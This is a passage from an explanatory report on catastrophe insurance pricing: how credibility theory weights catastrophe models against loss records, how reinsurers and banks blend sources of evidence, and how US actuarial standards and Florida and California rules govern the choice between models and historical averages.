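Albrecher and Beirlant argue that statistical methods are still essential because physical models, such as those for floods, are not designed to capture extremes fully. They acknowledge that the choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and the same is true when an insurer chooses the loss size above which to use a catastrophe model. But a catastrophe model can use evidence that a tail fitted only to losses can't, such as evidence about geological faults or the height of a river bank. If a region has no large losses on record, the insurer can fit a tail only by borrowing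 losses from elsewhere.

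## Weighting the model against the record

Instead of splicing, an actuary can use both sources for the same event and average them. The credibility weight, Z, is the share given to the observed data, from 0 to 1:

estimate = Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × model rate.

Suppose a model gives an event a rate of 0.01 a year, and the event has happened once in the insurer's 20-year record, an observed rate of 0.05. If the observed rate has a weight, Z, of 0.1, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.014. The model rate can itself be an average of several models. Splicing is the extreme case, with a Z of 1 below the threshold and 0 above it.

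The weight is meant to keep an insurer from overreacting to chance. Dean's *An Introduction to Credibility* simulates a small state where existing rates are exactly right, but five years of losses that happened to be low imply a rate cut of 28.3%. Dean gives that figure a weight of 10% and the assumption of no change a weight of 90%, which reduces the cut to 2.8%.

### Two ways to choose the weight

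In the older method, classical credibility, actuaries first decide how much data is needed for a weight of 1. For homeowners' insurance, the Insurance Services Office required 240,000 house-years before it fully trusted a state's own experience. With that much data, the observed result should be within 5% of the true value 90% of the time. With less data, the weight is the square root of the fraction of that standard reached, so 60,000 house-years would get a weight of 0.5.

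Classical credibility works badly for rare events. The Actuarial Community's *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), a textbook, calculates that an insurer needs 1,537 events for the observed number to be within 5% of the expected number 95% of the time. Event A, the $1,000 million loss in the first section's invented portfolio, has a rate of 0.01, so 1,537 occurrences would take about 154,000 years. A record with one occurrence would get a weight of √(1 ÷ 1,537), or 0.026. A record with none would get a weight of zero, although a long period without a loss is also evidence. The weight depends only on the amount of data, so a carefully built model would get the same weight as a carelessly built one.

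Bühlmann credibility, named after the Swiss mathematician Hans Bühlmann, corrects this. With T years of data,

Z = T ÷ (T + K).

K is the average variance of a single year's result due to chance, divided by the variance of the true rates around the starting estimate. Actuaries developed the formula for policyholders in one class, whose true rates differ from the class average. When the starting estimate comes from a catastrophe model, the denominator measures how far the true rate might be from the model's. A large K means the yearly results are noisy or the model is good, and either is a reason to give the record less weight.

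### Deriving the weight for event counts

For the number of events, the weight follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The actuary first expresses the model's rate as a prior, an estimate with its uncertainty before the new data. A convenient choice is a gamma distribution, which allows any positive rate λ. It has a shape a and a rate parameter b. Its mean is a ÷ b, its standard deviation is √a ÷ b, and its density is proportional to

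λ^(a−1) × exp(−bλ).

If events follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of N events in T years is proportional, as a function of λ, to

λ^N × exp(−λT).

Bayes' theorem multiplies the two:

λ^(a+N−1) × exp(−(b + T)λ).

This is another gamma distribution, with shape a + N and rate parameter b + T. It is the posterior, the estimate with its uncertainty after the new data. Its mean is

(a + N) ÷ (b + T).

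The same expression can be rearranged as a weighted average of the observed rate, N ÷ T, and the prior mean, a ÷ b:

[T ÷ (T + b)] × (N ÷ T) + [b ÷ (T + b)] × (a ÷ b).

So Z = T ÷ (T + b). The prior has the same effect as an earlier record of a events in b years, and b is the number of years of data the actuary thinks the model is worth.

Bühlmann's formula gives the same answer. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the numerator of K is a ÷ b. The denominator is the variance of the prior, a ÷ b², so K = b. For a prior with a different shape, the exact posterior mean may not be a weighted average of this kind, but Bühlmann's formula still gives the best approximation that is a straight-line function of the observed rate.

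### Twenty years of data on event A

An actuary who thinks the model's rate for event A could be off by about as much as the rate itself would set the prior's mean and standard deviation both to 0.01, which gives a = 1 and b = 100. With 20 years of data, Z is 20 ÷ 120, or 0.17. An actuary who trusts the model more might halve the standard deviation to 0.005, which gives a = 4 and b = 400. Z is then 20 ÷ 420, or 0.05.

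| Estimate of event A's rate | Z | No event in 20 years | One event | Two events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record alone | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Less trust in the model (a = 1, b = 100) | 0.17 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
| More trust in the model (a = 4, b = 400) | 0.05 | 0.0095 | 0.0119 | 0.0143 |

Both priors give much steadier estimates than the record alone. But after one event, the first actuary would charge $16.7 million a year for event A and the second $11.9 million. They have the same model and data, so the difference comes entirely from how much each trusts the model.

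More data would eventually bring the two actuaries' estimates together, but slowly. The record gets half the weight only when T equals b, which takes 100 years for the first actuary and 400 for the second. Twenty years of data also do little to reduce the uncertainty. Under the first prior, the 95% range for the rate is 0.0003 to 0.037 before the data and 0.0002 to 0.031 after 20 years without an event. The second range is equivalent to between about once in 4,700 years and once in 33.

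The weight is much higher for common events. If v is the prior's standard deviation divided by its mean, and E is the number of events that the model predicts for the period, the formula becomes

Z = Ev² ÷ (1 + Ev²).

| Event | Model rate | Events predicted in 20 years | Z if v = 1 | Z if v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

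An insurer should therefore calculate the weight separately for each size of loss. If it applied Bühlmann's formula to the portfolio's total annual loss, with all the model's rates uncertain by the same 50%, Z would be 0.17, which is far too low for event C and more than three times too high for event A. Separate weights also avoid splicing's abrupt change at the threshold.

### Deciding how far to trust the model

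The parameters a and b are hard for most people to interpret, so it helps to translate them into return periods. With a = 1 and b = 100, the actuary assumes a 5% chance that the true frequency of event A is higher than once in 33 years, and a 5% chance that it is lower than once in 1,900 years. With a = 4 and b = 400, these limits are once in 52 years and once in 290 years. A hurricane scientist unfamiliar with gamma distributions could then judge which range is more reasonable.

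Differences between models give another starting point. In Aon's comparison of four models for Texas, gusts above 170 mph have an average rate of 0.023 a year, with a standard deviation of about 80% of that. A gamma prior with the same mean and spread has a of about 1.6 and b of about 68, so 20 years of new data would get a weight of 0.23. The uncertainty is probably at least as large as this spread, since the models may share errors.

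An actuary can also estimate K from data on many similar risks. The actuary estimates the chance variation from how much each risk's results vary from year to year, and the variation in true rates from how much the risks' averages differ, after subtracting the part that chance would produce. Gogol's combined estimates for the four regions listed earlier imply weights of 0.18 to 0.40 on the recorded counts.

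This approach can fail when data are few. In one example from the Actuarial Community's textbook, one policyholder has 3, 0 and 0 claims in three years and another has 3, 0 and 3. Chance variation is so large that the estimated variance of the true rates is −0.5. A variance cannot be negative, so the weight cannot be calculated from the data. Catastrophe records often have the same problem. According to the textbook, actuaries sometimes choose K by judgement, balancing responsiveness to experience against stability.

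The insurer can't use its own record of event A to judge how far to trust the model's rate for that event, because the looser and firmer priors give nearly the same probabilities for the likely outcomes. The probability of no events in twenty years is 83% under the looser prior and 82% under the firmer one, and the probability of exactly one event is 14% and 16%, respectively.

Common events provide a better test. Suppose a model predicts four moderate storms in 20 years in each of 30 regions, and the regions' storms are independent. If the model's rates are exactly right, the variance of the counts across the regions should be about 4. If the rates are typically wrong by 50%, it should be about 8, and if they are typically wrong by 100%, about 20. The insurer could usually distinguish these cases. For an event with the rate of event A, the corresponding variances are 0.20, 0.21 and 0.24,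 which are too close for the insurer to distinguish.

The insurer can therefore measure the model's typical error for moderate storms and assume that the error for severe storms is at least as large, because the model is based on less evidence about them. This is still an assumption, but it is better than choosing a value of b to produce an acceptable premium. The insurer should also choose the prior before seeing the result, and report how much the load changes under a looser and a firmer prior.

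### Counting the same evidence twice

The formula requires the record to be new evidence. The most common misuse is to update a model with the same record the modeller used to build it.

Suppose a modeller knows only that event A happened once in the past 100 years, and so sets its rate at 0.01. This is the prior with a = 1 and b = 100. An insurer then updates it with its own record, which covers the last 20 of those 100 years. The table compares the result with the correct answer.

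| What the insurer does | Estimated rate | Correct rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the last 20 years, which include the event | 0.0167 | 0.01 |
| Adds the last 20 years, which do not include it | 0.0083 | 0.01 |
| Adds all 100 years again | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the first case the insurer counts one event as two, so its rate is 67% too high. In the second it counts 20 quiet years twice, so its rate is 17% too low. The error in the third case is harder to notice because the rate doesn't change, but the standard deviation falls from 0.01 to 0.007, so the insurer becomes more confident without any new information. The record should get zero weight in all three cases because the model already contains it.

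The data behind a model usually overlaps only partly with the historical losses, because modellers do not rely only on past events. But the storm records behind hurricane models include the storms in an insurer's claims, so the insurer can't treat its count of recent hurricanes as new evidence. Overlap is less of a problem when the model's rates come from other sources. For example, if a modeller estimates an earthquake rate only from the movement of a fault, the historical losses are mostly new evidence about frequency.

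One remedy is to update the model only with years after its data end. If a model's storm record stops in 2023, insurers have two years of new evidence at the end of 2025. Under the looser prior, Z is 2 ÷ 102, or 0.02. Two quiet years would lower the rate of event A only from 0.01 to 0.0098. If the event happened in one of those years, the observed rate would be 0.5, high enough that even this small weight would almost double the estimate, to 0.0196. Under the firmer prior, the estimate would rise only to 0.0124. The choice of prior matters most just after a disaster, when the insurer is under the most pressure to change its prices.

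Another remedy is to use only the difference between the insurer's losses and the industry's. Suppose an insurer has consistently paid 20% more in past storms than expected from its share of the insured property, perhaps because its houses have older roofs. A model fitted to industry losses can't already include that difference, so the insurer can use it to adjust the modelled damage. The adjustment doesn't help estimate how often storms occur, because the same storms hit the insurer's competitors. It would also count some evidence twice if the modeller had used this insurer's claims to set the damage functions, or if those claims made up much of the industry total.

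An insurer could also ask the modeller for event rates fitted without the most recent years, then update them with data from those years. If both do the work correctly, the results should be close to the modeller's current rates. The exercise is most useful for checking how strongly recent events have affected the model.

### Experience and exposure rating in reinsurance

Reinsurers face the same choice whenever they price a contract. They usually know little about the individual policies of the insurer buying the cover, but they receive a list of its past large claims and a summary of what it insures. *Generic framework for a coherent integration of experience and exposure rating* (Bernegger, 2024) describes how they use each.

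Experience rating starts from the client's past claims. The reinsurer adjusts them for inflation and growth, estimates the final cost of those still open, and applies the terms of the new contract. The result reflects the particular client, but large claims are few, the oldest may no longer be relevant, and the newest are incomplete. Exposure rating applies loss patterns from the wider market or a simulation, such as a catastrophe model, to what the client insures now. It can price losses that the client has never had, but it doesn't account for how the client's claims have differed from the market's.

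The standard practice is to calculate both prices and average them, using a credibility weight chosen by an expert. Another method uses losses in a lower layer, where claims are common, to correct the model's estimates for the layers above. If the exposure model predicts $2 million a year in the lower layer and the client's claims there total $3 million a year on average, the reinsurer raises the model's claim frequencies by 50% for losses of every size. Like the scaling of thunderstorm models, this assumes that the model is wrong by the same proportion for small and large losses.

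Bernegger proposes updating the exposure model itself instead of averaging two prices:

1. Run the model for each past year, with the property and contract terms of that year.
2. Compare the simulated claims with the client's actual claims, using a few summary measures such as the number of claims, their average size and the delay before the client reports them.
3. Use Bayes' theorem to adjust the model. For claim frequency, the model's rates are multiplied by exp(c), where c has a prior centred on zero, meaning no change.
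4. Run the adjusted model for the coming year and price the contract from it.

The method takes its prior from market data and updates it with the client's own claims, so it can reduce double counting if the client is a small part of the market. It also avoids restating old claims at today's values, because the model simulates old years as they were.

A simulated example tests the method on 12 years of claim counts, which rise from 3 in the first year to 13 in the last. The true expected number for the coming year is 18.3.

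| Version of the model | Expected claims in the coming year | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Before any adjustment | 22.7 | +24% |
| Adjusted by one factor for all years | 14.0 | −23% |
| Adjusted by a factor and a trend | 20.3 | +11% |

The single factor corrected the average of the past years but left the model's growth rate too low, so the forecast was about as wrong as before, but in the opposite direction. When Bernegger repeated the exercise with new random claims, adjusting by one factor gave steady forecasts with a consistent bias. Adding a trend removed most of the bias but made the forecasts vary much more. An insurer that updates a catastrophe model with a short record faces the same trade-off between bias and variability, with far fewer events.

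Bernegger argues that the integrated method is better than experience rating, exposure rating or an average of the two. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from invented data, not a comparison of real contracts. Bernegger also warns that the method is only as good as the weakest part of the exposure model, and that an overly simple model may do worse than experience rating alone. Bernegger has in mind clients that typically report 10 to 100 medium and large claims a year. For a hurricane that has struck once or never, the update would barely change the model's frequency, just as with the gamma prior.

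### Internal losses, outside losses and expert opinion in banks

Banks have tried to estimate rare losses from operational risk with even less physics to rely on. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Examples in Shevchenko's *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2008) include the £1.3 billion that Barings Bank lost in 1995 and the €4.9 billion that Société Générale lost in 2008. Basel II, a set of international banking rules, let banks use their own models, if regulators approved, to calculate the capital needed for such losses. The capital had to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand.

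A bank normally needed at least five years of its own losses, which would include few or no very large ones. The rules therefore also required it to use other banks' losses, expert assessments of possible scenarios, and information about its business and controls. Expert assessments are subjective. Other banks' losses are hard to apply directly because banks differ in size, and outside databases usually omit banks that collapsed, which removes some of the worst cases.

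Shevchenko reports that banks often combined these sources using improvised rules. Some estimated frequency as w × internal rate + (1 − w) × external rate, which is the credibility formula with a weight that an expert simply picked. Others pooled internal and external losses to estimate severity, so whichever source had more losses dominated the result.

*A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory* (Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) calculates the weights instead. Its model has three levels: the industry, the banks in it, and the "risk cells" into which each bank divides its business, such as fraud in retail banking. The cells in one bank resemble one another to some extent, and so do the banks in the industry. The estimate for a cell is a weighted average of the cell's own result and the bank's, and the estimate for the bank is a weighted average of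 its own result and the industry's. A cell's or bank's own result gets more weight if it has more data or if the cells or banks at that level differ more from one another.

An expert might judge that 1% of the losses above $1 million in one cell will exceed $10 million, and 2% in another. The model uses only the ratio these answers imply between the cells' tail parameters. The loss data determine the overall level, so an expert who is too pessimistic about every cell in the same proportion does not distort the estimates.

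In their example, they estimate the tail parameter of a Pareto distribution for a bank with ten cells, each with ten losses above $1 million. This parameter is one divided by the extreme value index in the previous section, so a higher value means fewer very large losses. The bank's own average of 3.16 gets a weight of 0.78 and the assumed industry figure of 5.0 gets the rest, so the combined figure for the bank is 3.56. Each cell's final estimate then gives a weight of about 0.45 to the cell's own result and 0.55 to the combined figure. Overall, the final estimate is about 45% the cell's own result, 43% the bank's average and 12% the industry figure.

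That 12% has a large effect on the estimated frequency of extreme losses. With a tail parameter of 3.16, about one loss in 1,400 would be more than ten times the threshold, compared with about one in 3,600 with 3.56. If the industry database lacks the banks that failed, it would make the estimated frequency too low for extreme losses, where accuracy matters most to the bank.

Bühlmann and colleagues model frequency at the same three levels, with a Poisson rate for each cell. An insurer could use this structure for catastrophes by replacing cells with territories and the bank with a wider region. But the formulas would then assume that territories are independent given their underlying rates, and one hurricane can strike several of them.

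### An update on worldwide disaster losses

*On the Approximation of Posterior Laws in Compound Loss Models* (Arandjelović, Shevchenko and Tzougas, 2026) updates estimates of frequency and severity together. Its data come from EM-DAT, an international disaster database, and include 370 droughts, earthquakes, floods, storms and wildfires from 2000 to 2025 that each caused more than $2.5 billion of inflation-adjusted damage. For each peril, the number of disasters follows a Poisson distribution and the damage from each follows a Pareto distribution. The parameters of both distributions have priors, which the data update.

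The prior mixes a gamma distribution with two others that have the same mean and variance but different shapes, so the simple formula no longer gives the full answer. The usual remedy is to run a long simulation for every new set of data. This study instead uses a neural network trained to generate the posterior distributions directly. Its median forecast for total damage in 2026 was $128.2 billion, compared with $127.8 billion from a long simulation. The network is therefore an accurate shortcut, but this comparison doesn't test whether the underlying model of disasters is right.

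A second test compared the total damage in each year from 2010 to 2025 with a forecast based on data up to the year before. All 16 totals fell within the 95% ranges. If the ranges were exactly right, this would happen about 44% of the time, so the result is consistent with a good model. But ranges that were much too wide would also have passed. For 2026, the forecast gives a 2.5% chance of damage above $986 billion, more than double the $433 billion in 2011, the costliest year in the data. The test forecasts also had a slight advantage, because the $2.5 billion threshold came from the full set of data, including later years.

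The study uses some evidence twice, since it sets the priors from the same disasters that then update them. This hardly affects the frequency estimates. Applying the Actuarial Community's method to the five perils' counts gives a K of about 0.4 years and a Z of more than 0.98 for the 26-year record. Such disasters average 14 a year worldwide, enough for the record to determine the estimate under almost any reasonable prior. For Event A, Z is only 0.05 or 0.17, so the record has little weight.

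A high Z doesn't correct the estimate for a changing rate, however. The data contain about 10 of these disasters a year from 2000 to 2009 and about 20 a year from 2020 to 2025. Part of the increase may come from growth in property, because the damage figures are adjusted for inflation but not for exposure. The model assumes a constant rate for each peril, so it gives the early years as much weight as the recent ones. Total damage exceeded the 2026 median forecast in every year from 2020 to 2025.

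The severity estimates create a different problem for insurers. The posterior leaves some chance, especially for earthquakes, that the Pareto tail is so heavy that average damage is infinite, so Arandjelović and colleagues report medians. Depending on the shape of the prior, they put the 1-in-200-year total at $4.0 trillion to $4.2 trillion, more than nine times the 2011 total. An insurer can't calculate a catastrophe load from a median, because the load has to cover the average loss. To use this method for pricing, it would first have to cap each loss.

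## What regulators and professional standards allow

Actuaries can't always use whichever method they think best. In the United States, professional standards describe what they should consider when estimating catastrophe losses, and state law can require or forbid a particular method. Florida requires insurers to estimate hurricane losses with an approved model. Until December 2024, California required them to estimate wildfire losses from past losses rather than a model.

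### What the actuarial standard asks for

The main professional guidance is the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 39* (2000). The actuary first considers whether the historical loss record represents the long-term frequency and severity of disasters, whether it fits the property now insured, and how much the estimate changes with a different choice of years. If the record isn't good enough, the actuary should consider adjusting it with other data or using a model.

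An appendix on common methods, which isn't part of the standard, describes a version of the excess wind procedure that combines historical losses with a model. The actuary calculates one excess factor from past losses, leaving out any storm more severe than a simulated once-in-50-years storm. The actuary then calculates a second factor for a hypothetical year that contains the simulated storm, and takes a weighted average of the two factors.

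The appendix doesn't specify the weights, but 1/50 would be natural for the year with the storm. If the two factors were 2% and 150%, the load would be 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 150%, or about 5% of other losses. This load includes nothing for the part of a loss above the once-in-50-years level, where a model is most useful.

In March 2026, the Actuarial Standards Board published a second draft revision of its 2000 standard. The board explains that the 2000 text treated historical data as the default, but that actuaries no longer worked that way by 2020. Under the draft, actuaries may use historical data or the output of one or more models, and may blend the two when they judge it appropriate. The draft's only example of blending is splicing with capped losses. It gives no formula for a credibility weight and refers actuaries to a separate standard on credibility.

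The draft gives more detailed advice than before on judging historical losses. It says actuaries should consider comparing past losses with model output to see whether those losses represent the long-term risk. They should also consider adjusting past losses for factors such as inflation, population shifts, larger homes, new building codes and past supply shortages. Model output may need adjusting for the same factors.

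The draft still treats models as a fallback in one respect. Its section on model output keeps the condition from 2000 that actuaries should consider a model if they believe the historical data don't sufficiently represent the exposure. Kent (2026), commenting for the American Academy of Actuaries' Casualty Practice Council, asked the board to delete this condition because an actuary may want to use a model no matter how good the historical data are.

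Kent's wording would also change "should consider" to "may consider". An actuary with poor historical data would then have no duty under that section to consider a model. Under another section, actuaries should still consider a stochastic model, which simulates many random events, when one is available, appropriate and practicable.

According to the draft, such a model may be unsuitable if it is at an early stage of development, if losses depend on changes in the law, or if new risks could emerge after the insurer has agreed to provide cover. In these cases, the actuary should consider analysing specific scenarios or using another reasonable method. The draft has more guidance than the 2000 version on catastrophes other than natural disasters, and its appendix mentions recent advances in artificial intelligence as a possible source of large liability losses.

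In September 2026, the Actuarial Standards Board still listed the new version as a draft on its news page and had not announced its adoption. It would take effect four months after adoption, so the 2000 version remains in force until at least January 2027.

Both versions leave the choice of method largely to the actuary's judgement. The two actuaries in the previous section, who weighted the same 20-year record at 0.17 and 0.05, could both comply. The draft would require them to disclose their data, methods and reasons, and to keep records that let another qualified actuary assess their work.

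State law overrides the standard. Under the 2000 version, if the two conflict, the actuary should calculate the rate as the law requires and tell the client or employer about any material difference from the rate the actuary would otherwise have calculated.

### Florida's unmodified models

As of 2024, the Florida Statutes' section *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* requires insurers filing residential hurricane rates to use methods or models that the commission has found accurate or reliable, and bars them from modifying or adjusting those methods or models.

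On a plain reading, the rule prevents an insurer from splicing the model's results with its own hurricane losses or giving those losses a credibility weight. Suppose an insurer's claims in past storms were 20% higher than the model estimated because the houses it insures have older roofs. It can't multiply the model's results by 1.2, but it can give the model more accurate information about the roofs.

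Past losses still affect the rate indirectly, because firms use them to build the models and the commission uses them to test the models. The insurer can't add the same storms again through its own record, which limits double counting. But it also can't use its claims to account for anything about the houses it insures that the model misses.

The legislature created the commission partly to settle disagreements among actuaries. Its 12 members include the state's insurance consumer advocate, a meteorologist, a statistician, a structural engineer and several actuaries. The commission revises its hurricane standards every odd-numbered year. Insurers can use a model for 120 days after its acceptance expires, which gives them time to switch.

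Despite the ban on adjustments, an insurer can choose the accepted model that suits it best. There are six accepted hurricane models, so this choice could matter more than many of the forbidden adjustments.

The statute expressly lets insurers use a straight average of model results for flood insurance on homes. It contains no such permission for hurricane rates, which suggests that averaging hurricane models might count as a forbidden adjustment, but the text doesn't settle this. A straight average weights every model equally, so an insurer can't choose the weights after seeing the results, though it might still choose which models to include.

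The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund has more freedom because it must use accepted methods and models only "to the extent feasible", and the statute doesn't forbid it from adjusting them. The weights described earlier for the fund and for the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association apply only to models and add up to 100%, so past claims get no direct weight in either calculation.

### California's 20-year average

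For about thirty years, California required insurers to calculate catastrophe losses for most kinds of property insurance from historical losses. As worded before December 2024, the *Catastrophe Adjustment* section of the California Code of Regulations required insurers to replace the catastrophe losses in recent years with a long-term average. For fire losses under homeowners' policies, the average had to cover at least 20 years. An insurer with too short a record had to add suitable data from elsewhere, and all insurers had to account for changes in the mix of property they covered.

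This average directly affected what insurers could charge, because California calculates a minimum and a maximum premium by formula. Wang (2025), a lawyer for the insurer State Farm General, supplied a copy of the rules for a rate hearing. For the minimum, the insurer takes its projected losses and legal defence costs, subtracts some investment and other income, and divides the result by

1 − efficiency standard − profit factor + variable investment income factor.

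The efficiency standard is the allowance for expenses. If the denominator is 0.7, an extra $10 of projected losses per house raises the minimum premium by about $14, before the deduction for investment income. An insurer that thought the 20-year average was too low couldn't simply add a larger margin, because the maximum premium limited its rates.

A fire that costs an insurer $200 million raises its 20-year average annual loss by $10 million for the next 20 years. If the insurer's business doesn't change, it will eventually collect the full $200 million through premiums, but only after the fire, so the calculation does more to recover past losses than to predict future ones.

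### Milliman's comparison of the two methods

*Use of Catastrophe Models in California Homeowners Ratemaking Formula* (Watkins and Lee, 2022) compares rates under this rule with rates from a wildfire model. Watkins and Lee worked for the actuarial firm Milliman, and two insurers' trade groups, the Personal Insurance Federation of California and the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, paid for the study.

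The study used a sample of about 750,000 real house locations, roughly 10% of California's single-family homes. Watkins and Lee used the state's formula to calculate rates for successive years, first with a 20-year average of losses as the catastrophe load and then with the average annual loss from CoreLogic's wildfire model. They kept everything else the same. They assumed that the insurer would ask each year for the midpoint between the minimum and maximum rate changes, and that the state would always agree.

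Under the historical method, the wildfire rate fell from $0.51 per $1,000 of insured value in 2010 to $0.41 in 2016, although the risk had not fallen. The decline came from a lack of extreme fires in the 20-year period, and probably also from the 1991 Oakland Hills fire dropping out of it. The fires of 2017 and 2018 then led to increases totalling 83%, and the rate reached $0.74 in 2019. The model's rate stayed between $0.70 and $0.71 throughout.

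The historical rate was below the model's in nine years out of ten. The average shortfall was 25% to 42% of the wildfire premium, or $79 to $151 per policy. In 2019, after the two bad fire years, the historical rate was about 6% higher than the model's.

Watkins and Lee tested only the two separate methods. The table shows how a weighted average of the two methods' rates would have performed, using $0.70 as the model's rate in both years. The weight of 0.17 is the one the looser prior gave to 20 years of data on event A in the previous section.

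| Weight on history | 2016 rate | 2019 rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (history only) | $0.41 | $0.74 | 80% |
| 0.5 | $0.56 | $0.72 | 30% |
| 0.17 | $0.65 | $0.71 | 9% |
| 0 (model only) | $0.70 | $0.70 | 0% |

Even a weight of 0.5 would have removed more than half of the increase. California could therefore have reduced its rate shocks while still giving historical losses some weight.

Watkins and Lee also extended the comparison to 2020 with three hypothetical fire seasons. The historical rate, which started at about $0.71, fell to $0.68 with a season without extreme fires, rose to $0.91 with a season as costly as 2018, and rose to $1.02 with a season 50% more costly than 2018. The model's rate stayed at about $0.70 in all three cases.

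The two methods differed most, in dollars, where homes meet wildland vegetation. In several years, the historical premium there was more than $300 per policy below the model's, compared with at most $26 elsewhere. This shortfall gives insurers a reason to avoid these areas. In another test, one insurer moved into riskier areas and another moved out of them. The historical method produced similar rates for both, while the model's rates rose for the first and fell for the second.

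This last result is the study's strongest argument for models. A 20-year average is based on past fires, so it can take many years to reflect a change in the insurer's business or in the safety of its houses. A study by the California Department of Insurance and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners found that rebuilding Los Angeles to a stricter wildfire standard would cut average annual losses by more than 30% (California Department of Insurance, 2026). An insurer could include this improvement in a model run as soon as the houses were built, if the model's damage functions covered it.

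But the comparison doesn't show that the model's rate was correct. Watkins and Lee didn't use real claims for the "historical" losses. They used CoreLogic's model to estimate what 12 of California's 13 most important fires from 1991 to 2018 would have cost the sample houses. They also treated the same model's average annual loss as the insurer's best estimate of the risk, so "underpriced" in the study means priced below the model. If the model's average was 40% too high, the correct rate would have been $0.50, and the historical rate of $0.51 in 2010 would have been almost right.

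The model's stability is also partly due to Watkins and Lee using the same model for the whole period. Real insurers face new versions, which can raise their estimated losses, as Verisk's did for the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association. A model removes the rate shock from a single bad fire season, but it can cause one when the modeller changes its assumptions.

### Wildfire models in return for more policies

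On 12 December 2024, California began allowing insurers to use wildfire models to set rates for home and commercial property insurance. *Use of Catastrophe Models*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, requires these insurers to follow the Actuarial Standards Board's standards, which makes the standards legally binding there. Insurers must also show that the model uses the best available science on frequency and damage, gives the most actuarially sound estimate of losses, and accounts for efforts to reduce risk, such as forest management and controlled burning.

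Insurers must run the model on the policies they had in force at the end of the latest year in their data. The state's insurance commissioner can also allow models for other perils if historical data are limited. But an insurer can't justify a model just because its own data are missing if the data exist elsewhere. The section refers to an insurer's "selected model(s)", which could include more than one, but it has no formula for weighting a model against past losses.

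In return, the insurer must commit to covering more homes in what the state calls distressed areas. These include postal areas that overlap a high fire-hazard zone and where the FAIR Plan, California's insurer of last resort, covers at least 15% of insured homes. They also include some areas with high premiums and low incomes, and whole counties where a large share of buildings are at high risk. The main commitment is

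required policies = statewide market share × 0.85 × insured homes in distressed areas.

Suppose an insurer has 5% of the state market and distressed areas contain a million insured homes. It must cover at least 42,500 of those homes (0.05 × 0.85 × 1,000,000) within two years. If it now covers 20,000, it has to add 22,500.

The regulations that Wang reprinted also let insurers increase their policies in distressed areas by 5% instead, which for this insurer means 1,000 new policies rather than 22,500. The California Department of Insurance told the public in *Commissioner Lara announces enforcement of regulation to expand insurance coverage across state* (2024) that major insurers must reach the 85% level, but the wording of the 5% option doesn't limit it to small companies. Insurers with less than $10 million of annual home premiums in California can use models without making either commitment.

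Insurers also don't have to take part in the programme, because they don't have to use models, according to a department statement quoted by Consumer Watchdog (2024), a California campaign group. After quiet years, a model will usually give a higher rate than the historical average, but after a disaster the historical average may be higher. Making the programme optional therefore creates a problem that neither method has by itself, because an insurer that could switch freely could always choose the higher rate.

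Event A in the first section's invented portfolio shows how much this could cost customers. The right provision for it is $10 million a year. A 20-year average of its losses is usually zero and matches that figure only in the long run. If the model is exactly right and the insurer always picks the higher of the model's figure and the 20-year average, its average provision is 10 + 10 × exp(−0.2), or $18.2 million, which is 82% too high.

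California's rules make it harder for insurers to switch methods, because insurers need approval for their rates and have to meet their commitments. According to Willkie's *California's Proposed Regulations to Enable Catastrophe Modeling* (2024), a law firm's summary of an earlier draft of the rules, insurers would also have to report their past catastrophe losses whichever method they used. A regulator could then compare the estimates from the two methods and ask an insurer that changed methods to explain why.

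### The argument over secret models

Consumer groups opposed the new rule before it took effect. In *Proposed Catastrophe Modeling and Ratemaking Regulation* (2024), the Consumer Federation of America warned that insurers would use models nobody could verify, that rates could become excessive, and that people in high-risk areas would still struggle to find cover. Consumer Watchdog (2024) called the proposal "riddled with loopholes" and predicted large, unjustified rate increases.

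The complaint about secrecy has a legal basis, because the public has a right to inspect all the information in a complete rate application, as the California Department of Insurance's *Notice of Proposed Action and Public Hearing* acknowledges. But modelling firms keep much of their work confidential. E&E News' *As insurers leave California, one vows to cover additional risky homes* quotes a critic of a filing by the insurer Mercury, who said of its model that "we can't check the numbers". The appendix to the 2000 actuarial standard had already noted that models' assumptions were often hard to find out, and that insurers had trouble getting approval for rates based on the models.

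California relies mainly on reviewing each model before insurers use it. The California Department of Insurance (2024) proposed that a panel of experts review models under its supervision, and that an official decide what information about the model must appear in rate applications. Any member of the public would be able to take part. The department later hired a model advisor to lead the reviews, and it uses its wildfire checklist to decide what information the modeller must provide.

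Florida has settled the same conflict differently. Its statute exempts trade secrets in hurricane and flood models from public records requirements, and the commission discusses them in closed meetings, which it must record. The state's insurance consumer advocate can see the material, but outside groups can't.

A public model would avoid the conflict, and Florida has had one for years. California's regulation supports creating one, and a group led by Cal Poly Humboldt had until April 2025 to recommend how to build it. The first three models to pass California's review all came from private firms.

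Not all consumer advocates opposed the change. In the department's December 2024 announcement, Amy Bach of United Policyholders said it should give consumers hope that competition and choice would return. The department chose which comments to include, so the announcement doesn't show how opinion was divided.

Secrecy is a disadvantage of using models. Anyone with an insurer's loss records can check a 20-year average, but an outsider can't check a private model's event rates or damage functions without the firm's help. Full access would let critics find programming errors, question default settings and see how much the rates depend on particular assumptions. They still couldn't learn how often a fire disaster like the one in Los Angeles will happen, because the fire record is too short.

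Whether the objection about higher rates holds depends on when an insurer switches to a catastrophe model. In Milliman's study, switching in 2016 would have raised the wildfire rate by about 70%, from $0.41 to $0.70, while switching in 2019 would have lowered it slightly. If the model is right, customers pay about the same in the long run under either method, but under the historical method they pay more after a disaster and less before it.

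### What has happened to California's rates

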